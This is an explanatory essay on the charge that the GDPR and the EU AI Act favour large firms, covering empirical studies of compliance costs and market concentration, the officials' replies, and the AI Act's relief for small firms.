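# How EU officials answer the charge that the GDPR and the AI Act favour large firms

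## The charge and the two laws it is aimed at

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data and has applied since 25 May 2018. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets duties for artificial intelligence systems and models according to their risk. Both laws apply to small and large firms, including companies outside the EU that serve people inside it.

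Critics object to that last feature. They argue that a company the size of Google can hire as many lawyers and engineers as a new law requires, while a start-up cannot, so a rule that lawmakers wrote with Google in mind may end up shielding Google from competitors. The entrenchment charge is this claim that a regulation strengthens dominant firms because its costs weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. Mark Zuckerberg raised it before the US Congress in April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, a research group at George Washington University, repeated it two years later. ITIF's *GDPR reduced EU VC investment in technology 26 percent* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, still opened with it.

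Two commissioners and two members of the European Parliament answered the charge for the EU. Margrethe Vestager, a Danish politician, was competition commissioner from 2014 to 2024 and also oversaw the Commission's digital policy from 2019. Thierry Breton, a former chief executive of the French IT company Atos, was internal market commissioner from 2019 to 2024 and was responsible for the AI Act proposal. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, steered the Act through Parliament as co-rapporteurs, the members who draft Parliament's position and negotiate the final text. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also answered the charge in its 2020 and 2024 reports on the GDPR.

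### What the laws require of a company

Under the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to use personal data needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent or a contract. It must tell people what it collects and respond when they ask to see, correct or delete their data, or to take it to another service (the right of data portability). It must also secure the data, report breaches, keep records, and assess the dangers before starting any risky processing. Some companies have to appoint a data protection officer. A supplier that handles data on another company's behalf has fewer direct duties, but its customers pass their own duties down to it through contracts and audits, as Decarolis and Firullo point out in *Unlocking growth* (2025), a paper that Amazon helped to fund.

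Each member state has an independent data protection authority that enforces the GDPR, and a European board coordinates them. If a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country of its main EU base takes the lead. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The AI Act works more like product-safety law. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Its main requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring or medical devices. The company that builds one must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, provide for logging and human oversight, test for accuracy and security, and complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on sale. A company that only uses such a system has lighter duties. Developers of general-purpose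 AI models, which others can adapt to many tasks, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A shop with a customer-service chatbot may have to do little more than make sure people know they are talking to a machine. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The highest fines, for banned practices, reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

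EU law defines an SME, a small or medium-sized enterprise, as a firm with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A start-up with sixty engineers and almost no sales therefore counts, even if it holds a great deal of investors' money. In 2025 the Commission proposed a further category, the small mid-cap, whose limits Decarolis and Firullo give as fewer than 750 employees and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. The GDPR makes little use of the SME definition, beyond excusing organisations with fewer than 250 staff from some record-keeping. The AI Act uses it more, for relief on matters such as fees and fines.

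### How the charge is supposed to work

The most familiar part of the argument concerns fixed costs, which do not grow with the size of the business. A firm has to read the law, map where its data is stored, rewrite its contracts and rebuild its database so that it can extract a customer's record. If two firms each spend €200,000 on this work, the bill is 10% of revenue for a firm with revenue of €2 million a year, and 0.0002% for one with €100 billion.

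In practice, compliance costs rise with a company's size, because a large company has more databases, products and countries to deal with. The GW Regulatory Studies Center cites an industry association's estimate that medium-sized companies spent close to $3 million on the GDPR in 2017 and 2018, and the average Fortune 500 company $16 million. The larger companies spent more than five times as much but earn far more than five times as much, so the cost is still a smaller share of their earnings, though the gap is narrower than in the example. The expense also continues after the first year. The industry experts whom Decarolis and Firullo interviewed put the continuing cost of working out what the law means in practice well above the cost of the technical work.

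The need for consent would favour large firms even if compliance were free. A person who uses a search engine or a social network every day will probably click "accept" when it asks, but has never heard of the advertising company that supplies a newspaper's website and has no reason to trust it. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview written as a forecast, therefore expects companies with direct consumer relationships to have an advantage over third-party advertising firms. A platform with many services can also use data it collects in one to improve another, whereas a small firm that buys data from outside needs fresh permission. That advantage depends partly on enforcement, because the GDPR limits the use of data to the purpose for which a company collected it. In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice backed the national competition authority's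 objections to the way Facebook combined data from its services.

The last mechanism depends on the choices of other businesses. A news site typically loads code from a dozen or more outside suppliers, which place advertisements, count visitors or host video. Under the GDPR, the site can be liable for what those suppliers do with its readers' data. Checking each supplier is slow, but the site can reduce its risk by dropping the ones it knows least about, which tend to be small, and keeping large ones such as Google.

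The charge of entrenchment often combines three claims. The cost claim is that regulation is expensive, the size claim is that it is relatively more expensive for small firms, and the market-share claim is that dominant firms end up with a larger part of the market. None of them implies the next. An expensive rule could cost every firm the same percentage of revenue. A rule could also be very burdensome for dentists and hotels without affecting Google's position, because they do not compete with Google. The market-share claim could even be true while the size claim was false, if websites dropped small suppliers that had complied fully and at little cost. Only the market-share claim amounts to entrenchment in the full sense, but much of the evidence critics cite concerns the other two.

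### What the studies of the GDPR found

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) is the study that bears most directly on market share. During 2018 the researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites, made up of the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They used a connection that made them appear to be browsing from France, and on each visit they recorded which outside suppliers the site used. One week after the GDPR began to apply, the sites had cut their use of suppliers by 15%, and concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17%.

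The measure of concentration was the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The concentration index approaches zero in a market of many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. For web suppliers as a whole it rose 17%, from 146 to 171, which is a small change on that scale. But that figure combines suppliers that do not compete with each other, so the separate categories are more informative. In advertising the index rose by 25.3%. In visitor measurement, where Google Analytics dominates, it rose by 239 points from a starting level above 4,000; US regulators look closely at mergers that add 100. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. With Google and Facebook excluded from the calculation, concentration fell.

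Johnson and colleagues also ran a rough test of the consent mechanism. Concentration rose by a similar amount among sites with a consent tool (19.8%) and sites without one (16.5%). They conclude that websites' choices drove the change, not users'. That fits the liability argument and offers little support for the consent argument, at least in this market.

Most of the increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, when overall concentration was 0.6% above its starting point, though advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports the 17% rise but leaves out the reversal. The cause of the reversal is uncertain. The web-supplier business had been growing for years, and sites may have resumed adding suppliers. They may also have noticed that nobody was punishing them, since authorities issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. If so, 2018 shows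 the effect of a strict law without enforcement, and steady enforcement might have kept concentration up. Johnson and colleagues warn against reading too much into the later figures. They also did not observe prices, so they cannot tell whether the larger suppliers used their position to charge more.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration in web technology rose, with most suppliers losing market share. But concentration may have fallen in social media. Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, estimates that the GDPR significantly reduced it in the EU market between 2015 and 2020, with a stronger effect on large companies.

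Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the arrival of new ones fell by 47.2%. The apps that left had accounted for about 3.3% of usage. The drop in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%.

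Janßen and colleagues had no group of apps that the law clearly left unaffected, so it is hard to tell whether the GDPR caused this. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, as did between 37.7% and 50% of apps from six other countries, including India and Japan. They take this as a sign of how far the law reached, but it could also be a sign of another cause. Kollnig and Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) proposed Google's removal of outdated apps, announced in December 2017 as its first large clear-out in ten years. The total on Google's store dropped by more than 116,000 in a single day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store showed no similar fall.

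That is a serious objection to the figure for exits. It works less well against the figure for new apps, because the number of new apps on Apple's store also halved, which Google's clean-up of its own store cannot explain. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019, and one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. But both headline figures count apps regardless of who made them, so they support the cost claim without showing that the leading app companies gained ground.

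The best evidence for the size claim comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024, revised February 2026). They used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR, the EU firms were storing 26% less data than the comparison group. From changes of this kind, they inferred that the law had raised the cost of data by 22% on average, by 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and by about 14% for the largest fifth. These are variable costs, which grow with the amount of data, so this gap is in addition to any that fixed costs create.

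The same paper is evidence against the claim that the burden is crushing. Data is a small part of what most firms spend, and total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The paper also cannot settle the market-share claim, because Demirer and colleagues excluded multinationals to get a clean comparison. The "largest" firms in their data are therefore large domestic firms, and the sample does not include the companies at the centre of the entrenchment charge.

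Research on profits supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, found that profits fell by 2.1% among the technology firms most exposed to European consumers, while sales held steady. The effect on profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019. Small firms did worse when size was measured by staff or assets, but not when it was measured by sales. The data over-represents large companies, and Frey and Presidente do not claim to prove causation. An earlier draft, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), made stronger claims and estimated the loss for small technology firms at almost double the average.

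The GDPR may burden small firms less in practice than it does on paper, which weakens the claim that it favours large ones. Decarolis and Firullo report that many SMEs do not comply in full and that authorities watch them less closely, leaving larger competitors to bear the full cost of compliance. A small firm that ignores the law saves that money, at least until someone files a complaint or a large customer asks to see its paperwork.

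Reviews of this literature mostly find harm, with reservations. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, concludes that economists have "largely—though not universally" documented damage to firms, and stresses how hard it is to find a control group for a law with worldwide reach. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2025), warns that existing studies may overestimate compliance costs and that nobody has confirmed early forecasts of damage to the wider economy. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it is hardly neutral, but its second point is fair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026), another review, calls the overall costs modest and treats their unequal distribution as the robust result, with small firms paying and large ones benefiting from the resulting concentration. There is good evidence that small firms paid more, but the evidence on concentration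 comes mainly from one industry, where most of the measured rise had disappeared within seven months.

All of this evidence concerns the GDPR. The AI Act is too recent, and its duties are taking effect too gradually, for comparable studies, so its critics argue largely by analogy with the GDPR. The analogy is strongest for fixed costs, because a ten-person company and a very large one must both document and test a high-risk system before selling it. It barely applies to consent, because the Act's main duties don't depend on consent. The liability mechanism could reappear in a new form if hospitals and employers decide that the AI supplier with the largest compliance department is the safest.

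## 2018 to 2021: defending the GDPR

### Vestager's reply to Zuckerberg

When Zuckerberg testified to Congress, Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska said he worried that regulation can "cement the dominant power", according to Sullivan's office, and pointed to Dodd-Frank, the American banking law of 2010. Zuckerberg agreed, saying that a company like Facebook "inherently just has the resources" to comply with more rules, while a company that is just starting may struggle. He denied that Facebook would try to use regulation to cement its dominance.

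On 12 April 2018 the American radio programme Marketplace played the exchange to Vestager. *Europe's top antitrust official* (Brancaccio and Nguyen, 2018) is an edited transcript of the interview. In it, Vestager agreed outright that under too heavy a burden, small businesses "will never ever be able to compete with the bigger guys", and said lawmakers therefore have to ask how a proposal would work in practice. But she added that if nobody regulates the market, "competition will never take place", because the laws of the jungle take over.

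That second point is a good defence of competition law, which Vestager herself enforced. Competition law can stop a dominant search engine from burying a small rival in its results, and without that protection the rival may have no chance. It is harder to see how the rival gains from a duty to document its own use of personal data. Most critics were complaining about how the cost of the rules fell on firms of different sizes, not comparing the GDPR with having no rules. A market can have rules that cost small firms less.

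Earlier in the same interview, she made a better argument: ignoring people's privacy shouldn't give a company a competitive edge. Suppose one social network records everything its users do and uses the data to sell advertising, while another collects only what it needs. The second network earns less per user and may go under, even if people prefer it. A common minimum standard removes that disadvantage, provided that authorities enforce it against the biggest collectors of data.

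In the summer of 2018 Vestager went further and played down the burden itself. Sustainia's *Margrethe Vestager is fighting an adversary greater than Silicon Valley* reports that she dismissed complaints about compliance by pointing to lighter rules for small and medium-sized businesses, especially those that hold no data. Little in the GDPR supported this. Its only explicit relief for small firms was an exemption from record-keeping, which the Commission called "very narrow" two years later.

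She was more cautious about whether companies had begun to compete on privacy. She told Baker in *Vestager on the intersection of data and competition* that they might, but that there was "some way to go". She also raised a problem that the GDPR does little to solve. People routinely give large companies what she called a "royalty-free license" to their data, while small companies need access to large amounts of data to innovate. She thought the next phase was to work out how to give them that access.

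Over the following year she began to describe the GDPR as one of several laws that the EU would need. Competition Policy International reported that at the SXSW festival in Texas in March 2019, she argued against breaking up the big technology companies and for regulating access to data. That November she gave the keynote at a congress of privacy professionals in Brussels. She said that strong privacy rules help people compare services, but that nobody can keep up with the policies of dozens of websites and apps. She called for strong enforcement of both privacy and competition law, saying that neither could replace the other. IAPP reported her as saying that companies that used their control of data to shut out competitors might have to share it.

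### The Commission's case in June 2020

The GDPR required the Commission to review it after two years. The Commission published its review, *Data protection as a pillar of citizens’ empowerment*, on 24 June 2020, with a much longer staff working document. Both contain a chapter on businesses, and these chapters offer the closest thing to an official answer from this period to the charge that the GDPR entrenches large firms.

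The European Commission's first argument was that a single law helps businesses. In *Two years of the GDPR* (2020), its summary for the public, it wrote that businesses, including SMEs, now had "just one set of rules". The GDPR had replaced the separate national laws that member states passed under a 1995 directive. This bears on the charge because reading a law is a fixed cost. A small company that sells in five countries saves a good deal by reading one law instead of five, and the saving is larger relative to its revenue than it would be for Google. Small businesses that operate in only one country, such as a local dentist, do not get this saving.

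The single law was also less uniform than the summary suggested. In the staff working document, the European Commission listed remaining national differences. Nine member states let children consent to online services on their own from the age of 16, eight from 13, six from 14 and three from 15. An app maker with young users therefore still had to check each country's rules. Businesses and other interested parties told the Commission that such differences considerably raised the cost of compliance.

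The Commission claimed that the GDPR created a level playing field as well as a single set of rules. In these documents, "level playing field" mainly means that companies based in the EU and companies based elsewhere are treated equally. Foreign companies that serve people in the EU can't undercut European competitors by ignoring the GDPR. Since most of the dominant platforms are American, this does benefit some small European firms. But it doesn't address the critics' complaint, which was that the same rules were less of a burden for Google than for smaller firms.

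Equal rules can even widen an existing gap. Prasad, in *GDPR Two Years Later*, gives the example of Google, which merged 60 separate privacy notices into one in 2012. This made it easy for Google to combine data from its different services once a user had agreed. By contrast, a company that passes data to another company has to make sure that the recipient keeps to what the user agreed to.

The Commission also argued that privacy was becoming "an important competitive parameter", which would help a small company with a more private product win customers from a large one. It offered thin evidence for this, citing a 2019 survey of 2,600 consumers by Cisco, which sells network and security equipment, and reporting only that "a significant number" had taken steps such as changing providers. It also acknowledged in the staff working document that a few major digital companies made the most private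 settings difficult to choose. Users who can't easily find the private option on a service they already have are unlikely to compare it with a competitor's.

Vestager conceded most of this in May 2021. She told the legal scholar Anu Bradford, in Project Syndicate's *Europe's Digital Future*, that one would expect a competitive market to offer many more services with privacy built in by default. The best recent example of competition on privacy was Apple's new rule that apps must ask before they track people. Vestager welcomed the rule, provided Apple applied it to itself. Bradford pointed out that others saw it as a way for Apple to entrench its dominant position.

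### Portability

The European Commission's argument about data portability is the one that most directly concerns the position of dominant firms. A person who has spent ten years on one service has built up playlists, purchases or a payment history, and starts from nothing on a new one. If she can take the data with her, switching is easier, and the new service can give her useful results from the first day. The Commission therefore wrote that portability had "the potential to lower the barriers to entry".

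This benefit was still only potential, because hardly anyone was using the right to data portability in this way. The Commission reported that effective use was limited to a few sectors, such as banking and telecommunications, and in the staff working document it added water and heating meters. Critics had located the problem in other sectors. The Commission also explained in the working document that companies often had no common format for handing over the data. As a remedy, it considered requiring technical interfaces through which data could move in real time. Without them, a user typically has to download a file from the old service, and the new one may not be able to read it.

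Portability also has a limit that better formats would not remove, because people who leave a social network can take their photographs but not their friends, who are usually the reason they joined. The right is more useful for a bank account or a music service, whose value depends less on who else uses it. Every company has to honour requests for data, so small firms have to build an export function too. In 2020 they had to pay for this even though they had yet to benefit from portability.

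### Costs, trust and enforcement

The European Commission briefly acknowledged in the staff working document that data protection rules have "inherent compliance costs", but argued that greater trust in digital innovation and the benefits to society of respecting a fundamental right outweigh them. Vestager had made the same case in June 2018, when she called the GDPR "a way of creating trust" in remarks reported by The Next Web (2018).

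The Commission gave no figure for either the costs or the benefits. It had also written in the main report that it was too early for definite conclusions about how the GDPR was working, which is hard to reconcile with its unqualified statement that the benefits were larger. Even if they were larger in total, that would not answer the charge, which concerns how the costs and benefits are distributed. Society as a whole might gain while small firms paid more than their share, and customers' new trust might go mostly to brands they already knew. The appeal to a fundamental right is a strong defence of having a privacy law, since few people would give up a right merely because protecting it costs money, but it doesn't show that the costs fall evenly.

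The Commission also argued that effective enforcement prevents companies that break the rules from profiting from the trust that law-abiding ones have built. Vestager made the same argument on Marketplace when she spoke about competitive edges.

By the end of November 2019, 22 national authorities had issued about 785 fines. The largest example in the staff working document was the €50 million fine that the French authority imposed on Google over how it obtained consent. That was about 0.04% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, or roughly a hundredth of the legal maximum. Other examples included fines on the Austrian postal service (€18 million), a German property company (€14.5 million) and the Spanish football league (€250,000).

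Most of the important cases against the platforms had not finished. The Irish authority had led 127 cross-border cases by the end of 2019, more than any other authority, because so many technology companies have their European base in Ireland. It had 140 staff. On 22 May 2020, almost two years after the GDPR began to apply, it sent the other authorities a draft decision on Twitter and announced that it was preparing another on WhatsApp. The Commission called strong enforcement against large platforms "an essential element for protecting individuals", and noted that civil society groups saw no fundamental change in how those companies handled data.

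In *The GDPR two years on*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, complained that the global platforms seemed to have no trouble with the GDPR, while its "one-size-fits-all" approach had required considerable effort from smaller businesses. The association wanted more attention to small firms' needs and, above all, tougher action against big technology companies, if necessary by a central European authority, so that they could no longer in effect choose their regulator. It did not ask for repeal, and it acknowledged that some small technology firms had found a market for software that complies with the law.

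The effect of tougher enforcement on dominant firms depends on who is fined and for what. Fining Google for obtaining consent unlawfully would reduce any advantage it gets from breaking the rules. Fining news sites for the conduct of their outside suppliers could strengthen dominant firms, since Johnson and colleagues found that sites worried about liability tended to drop the smaller suppliers. The Commission did not discuss this difference when it argued for enforcement.

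The evidence it collected could not have settled the matter either. It relied on contributions from governments, Parliament and data protection authorities, and on a questionnaire answered by an expert group of businesses, academics and civil society organisations. These sources showed that small firms were struggling, but they could not show whether Google's share of a market had risen or fallen. The chapter on businesses contains no market shares, although the finding that web suppliers had become more concentrated was already circulating that year.

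### Why the Commission refused exemptions by size

In the staff working document, the Commission reported a general perception, shared by Parliament, the member states' governments and the data protection authorities, that applying the GDPR was "especially challenging" for small firms. But it refused to exempt them from parts of the regulation, writing that exemptions by size would not be appropriate because a company's size "is not in itself an indication of the risks" that its use of data creates. Under this risk-based approach, duties depend on the harm an activity could cause.

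This argument is hard to fault on privacy grounds. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy whose use of Facebook data had brought Zuckerberg before Congress, was tiny compared with Facebook. A start-up with eight employees and a pregnancy-tracking app may hold far more sensitive data than a steelworks with eight thousand. If the start-up leaks that data, its small size does not reduce the harm to users. The Commission also applied the principle consistently, criticising Germany for requiring a data protection officer wherever 20 or more employees regularly handled personal data by computer, regardless of the risk.

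But the argument is about the harm a firm could do, while the charge is about its ability to pay for compliance. Even if size is a poor guide to harm, it may be a good guide to whether a firm can afford a lawyer. Lawmakers could have accounted for both by setting the substantive protections according to risk and easing paperwork, fees or deadlines for small firms.

A different objection is that market power itself creates risk. *Towards smarter regulation in the areas of competition* argues that enforcing data protection and consumer law in the same way regardless of a firm's market power leaves the customers of powerful firms less well protected. Someone who dislikes a small shop's privacy policy can go elsewhere, which is much harder with a dominant platform. The paper proposes expecting more of powerful firms without reducing the protections that small firms owe their customers.

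The GDPR already contained one exemption by size. Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff from keeping records of how they use personal data, unless the processing is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive information such as health data or criminal convictions. If any one of these conditions applies, the organisation must record that processing. Running a monthly payroll or maintaining a customer list is more than occasional, so almost every business has to keep some records.

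In the staff working document, the European Commission agreed that the exemption was "very narrow" and that small firms found the record-keeping duty cumbersome, but it thought they should not overestimate the work. It argued that a company whose main business is not data could keep a simple record, perhaps using an authority's template, and that anyone who handles personal data ought to know what they hold. That is a reasonable answer for this one duty. But the same document describes small firms waiting too long for advice from the authorities and then paying outside consultants and lawyers, and a template for records does not reduce those costs.

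The Commission offered SMEs help instead of exemptions, including guidance, hotlines, seminars and model contracts. It had given €5 million in grants for this work, mostly through the national authorities, and planned to add €1 million in 2020. The EU has about 25 million SMEs, so the €5 million comes to about 20 cents each. However, the Commission also promised to explore an amendment on record-keeping for SMEs whose core business is not personal data, an idea it returned to in 2025.

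### The Digital Markets Act as an answer

In September 2021, a New Statesman interviewer put to Vestager the critics' view that the technology giants had used the GDPR to entrench their power. "Perfection, no matter how you combine it, is out of reach," she replied, referring to the combination of privacy and competition. She still thought it essential that people control who has access to their data, and she pointed to new legislation on gatekeepers to address the power of the largest companies. She did not dispute the criticism with figures or repeat that the GDPR fosters competition.

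That legislation was the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission had proposed in December 2020. It applies to a few very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers, such as app stores, search engines and social networks. Competition law works case by case, and only after the damage has begun. The Commission began investigating Google's shopping service in 2010, and a study a decade later found that less than 1% of the traffic to that service was going on to rival sites, the New Statesman reported. The Digital Markets Act instead sets out the largest platforms' duties and prohibitions in advance. Vestager said the aim was speed, so that cases would not be "hung up in court for maybe a small decade".

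Several of the duties address the GDPR's weaknesses on competition. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from its different services without the user's consent, which limits the advantage that Prasad described. It must also let users move their data continuously and in real time, the technical step that had been missing from data portability. Vestager told Project Syndicate that a market could have "both giant gatekeepers and a vibrant ecosystem" of new companies.

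Vestager had given up the 2020 report's more ambitious claim, that the GDPR would itself open markets through portability and consumers' taste for privacy. If that had been happening on any scale, she could easily have cited it in her answer to the New Statesman. But she was not admitting that the GDPR had caused the problem. The Google shopping case began eight years before the GDPR applied, and digital markets tend towards concentration for reasons unrelated to privacy law, such as the advantage of using a service that everyone else uses. Vestager had also said since 2019 that privacy and competition needed separate rules.

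The new law also based duties on company size, which the Commission had refused to do in the GDPR. The final version presumes a company is a gatekeeper if, among other things, it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and a service with 45 million monthly users in the EU. This doesn't formally contradict the Commission's position on the GDPR, because a law about market power has to measure it. But the EU was now willing to add duties for companies above a size threshold, while still declining to remove GDPR duties from smaller ones.

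The Digital Markets Act therefore addresses only part of the charge, because it does not change what a ten-person company spends on complying with the GDPR. It may stop a dominant platform from using its position against smaller rivals, but it did not bind the first gatekeepers until March 2024, almost six years after the GDPR began to apply.

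## 2021 to 2024: the AI Act's provisions for small firms

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ten months after it had declined to exempt small firms from parts of the GDPR. The Commission kept the same risk-based approach, so a high-risk AI system has to meet the same basic requirements regardless of the size of the firm that built it. But the officials who worked on the Act knew of the complaints about the GDPR and talked about small firms from the start.

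### Lawyers and technical standards

Tudorache, who then chaired Parliament's special committee on AI and would soon be negotiating the Act, gave his first reaction two weeks later in Science|Business' *EU's artificial intelligence rules must not block innovation* (2021). He said "the ultimate test" was how much of a burden the rules would put on businesses and developers. He made the fixed-cost argument that a developer trying to work out what the law required might need a lawyer, "which is a burden and a cost". He also worried that governments would interpret the Act differently, as they had when the GDPR turned into "27 mini-GDPRs".

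In early 2022, Benifei became co-rapporteur for the internal market committee and Tudorache for the civil liberties committee. In an interview that Lin published in *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), Tudorache later explained how they had tried to help small firms. "The one thing that we did differently from the GDPR", he said, was to have European standards bodies write technical standards for the law.

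The Act requires, for example, that developers of high-risk systems check the quality of their training data. A standard would spell out which checks to run and what to record. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In many cases it can also assess its own system, without paying an outside body. Tudorache had in mind "a startup of two or three people" whose engineers could read the standard and do the work themselves.

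The argument about standards is the one from officials that most directly addresses the cost to small firms. A good standard would reduce the cost of interpreting the law, which had burdened companies under the GDPR. But the standards did not exist when Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, and Tudorache gave the standards bodies another two years to deliver them. Large companies can also afford to send staff to the committees that write standards, while a start-up of three people can hardly spare one. The Act requires member states to "facilitate" the participation of SMEs but does not specify how.

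### Breton and Vestager on legal certainty

In June 2023, days after Parliament voted on its negotiating position, Breton wrote in *Artificial intelligence* (2023) that "it is regulation that gives start-ups the legal certainty they need to innovate". He compared AI to the first cars, which people enjoyed but which caused accidents that led to road safety rules. When the negotiators reached a deal that December, he called the Act "a launchpad for EU startups and researchers" in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023).

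The French president, Emmanuel Macron, thought the deal could leave European technology companies behind their American and Chinese competitors. France, supported by Germany and at first by Italy, had objected above all to the rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Vestager responded in an interview with the Financial Times, reported by the Italian news agency ANSA. She said the Act would strengthen innovation and research and create predictability and legal certainty. She added that companies that developed or used foundation models would know in advance what the authorities would check.

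Macron was worried about Europe's position against other countries. That is a different complaint from the charge that the rules entrench large firms, though the two overlap because the leading AI companies are mostly American. Vestager's answer is weak against both because legal certainty is useful to companies of every size and nationality. If Google and a start-up both learn exactly what the law requires, the start-up still has to spend a larger share of its revenue on complying.

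Legal certainty may well be worth more to small firms than to large ones, which would strengthen the argument. Google can pay for several legal opinions and survive having to withdraw a product. A start-up may have only one product, and its investors may refuse to fund something that could turn out to be illegal. But Breton and Vestager did not make this comparison, and it helps their case only if the Act is clear enough for a small firm to understand.

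DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include 100 large corporations, published *Sandboxing the AI Act* in 2023. The project it called a sandbox consisted of interviews with nine European start-ups and smaller companies in March and April that year. About two-thirds of the companies had only a basic knowledge of the proposed Act. Many did not know which risk category their product belonged to, and one had to reconsider its belief that its system was not high-risk. Half expected to need six to twelve months to comply, and others more than a year once the standards were ready.

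All the companies expected extra costs, though none could say how large. They thought the costs would be harder on SMEs and start-ups, mainly because staff would have to work on compliance instead of developing the product. Jonas Andrulis of the German AI company Aleph Alpha said investors were pushing the company to focus on the US market first.

The interviews also gave Breton some support. Aleksander Tsuiman of Veriff, an Estonian company that checks people's identities online, welcomed a rule as uniform as possible across the EU. Others thought common standards would help investors judge AI companies, and customers would prefer suppliers who could show that their systems were safe. Companies that expected to fall outside the high-risk category were fairly relaxed.

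DIGITALEUROPE acknowledges that nine companies are too few to generalise from. It also chose them from nominees for its own award, and they were discussing a draft. But their answers suggest that the certainty Breton promised would come only with the standards, and that until then the Act would add to uncertainty.

Both commissioners recognised that European start-ups had problems that regulation could not solve. Vestager mentioned their poorer access to venture capital and said that investment and customers mattered too. Later in 2023, in *EU leadership in trustworthy AI*, Breton offered start-ups access to the EU's public supercomputers, which he said could cut model training from months or years to days or weeks. This could help an AI company that cannot afford enough computing power more than any relief from paperwork. But the offer was only for the "most promising" start-ups, and it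 would not help a small firm whose main difficulty was certifying a product it had already built.

### What the Act was expected to cost

In a 2021 study for the Commission, the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, estimated the cost of the proposed AI Act. Their best-known figure put the cost of compliance at 17% of total investment in AI, and DataGuidance used it in the title of *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, used the same figure to calculate that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025.

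CEPS (2021) replied that this misused its work. The calculation applied an upper limit to all spending on AI, although the Act's main requirements cover only high-risk systems. It also made no allowance for the testing and documentation that companies would do without the law ("business as usual"). The 17% is therefore closer to the cost for a company that builds a high-risk system and had done none of this work before.

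Even if the 17% figure were right for every company, it would be the same share for large and small firms, so it supports only the claim about cost. The evidence for a heavier burden on small firms concerns the quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. Much of the cost of setting one up is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue.

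Voss (2022), a German conservative in the European Parliament, assumed that an average SME has a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, and calculated that the cost of such a system would reduce its profits by 40%. That implies a cost of about €400,000. He warned that this could keep out new companies, which would have to build the system from scratch before they sold anything. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* gives a similar figure of around €300,000 for a small business launching one AI product, and attributes it to Commission data. Neither amount would apply to the typical SME, which uses AI made by someone else or does not use AI. For a young company with a high-risk product, though, either amount could equal the salaries of several engineers.

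Haataja and Bryson (2021) noted in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission's impact assessment drew on the CEPS study but in places excluded some of its cost categories. Voss saw a parallel with the GDPR, for which the Commission's assessment had counted what businesses would save by having one set of rules, but not what they would spend on complying with it. The AI Act did have a published estimate of compliance costs, although all of these figures were forecasts based on a draft.

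### What the final text gives small firms

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a guide to the Act, counts 38 mentions of SMEs in the text. Most concern the procedures for complying and do not change the requirements themselves. Under Article 11, the Commission must produce a simplified form for small and microenterprises to use for the technical documentation of high-risk systems, and national authorities must accept it. The form saves a company time in writing up its tests, but the company still has to run them.

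Article 62 contains most of the practical support. Member states must organise training for SMEs, answer their questions and give those based in the EU priority in regulatory sandboxes (European Commission, *Article 62*). The AI Office must provide templates and a website with information on the Act. Much of this resembles the help the Commission offered under the GDPR, but the Act makes it a legal duty. Fees for conformity assessment must also be reduced in proportion to the firm's size, though this helps only start-ups that need an outside body to approve their product.

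Only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets, received relief from part of a requirement. The 2024 wording, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 63*, allows them to follow some elements of the quality management system in a simplified way. They must still meet all the other requirements for high-risk systems. Firms with "partner" or "linked" enterprises do not qualify, which can rule out a start-up with a large corporate investor. A company of 15 people also gets no relief under this article, though it might find a quality management system almost as hard to pay for.

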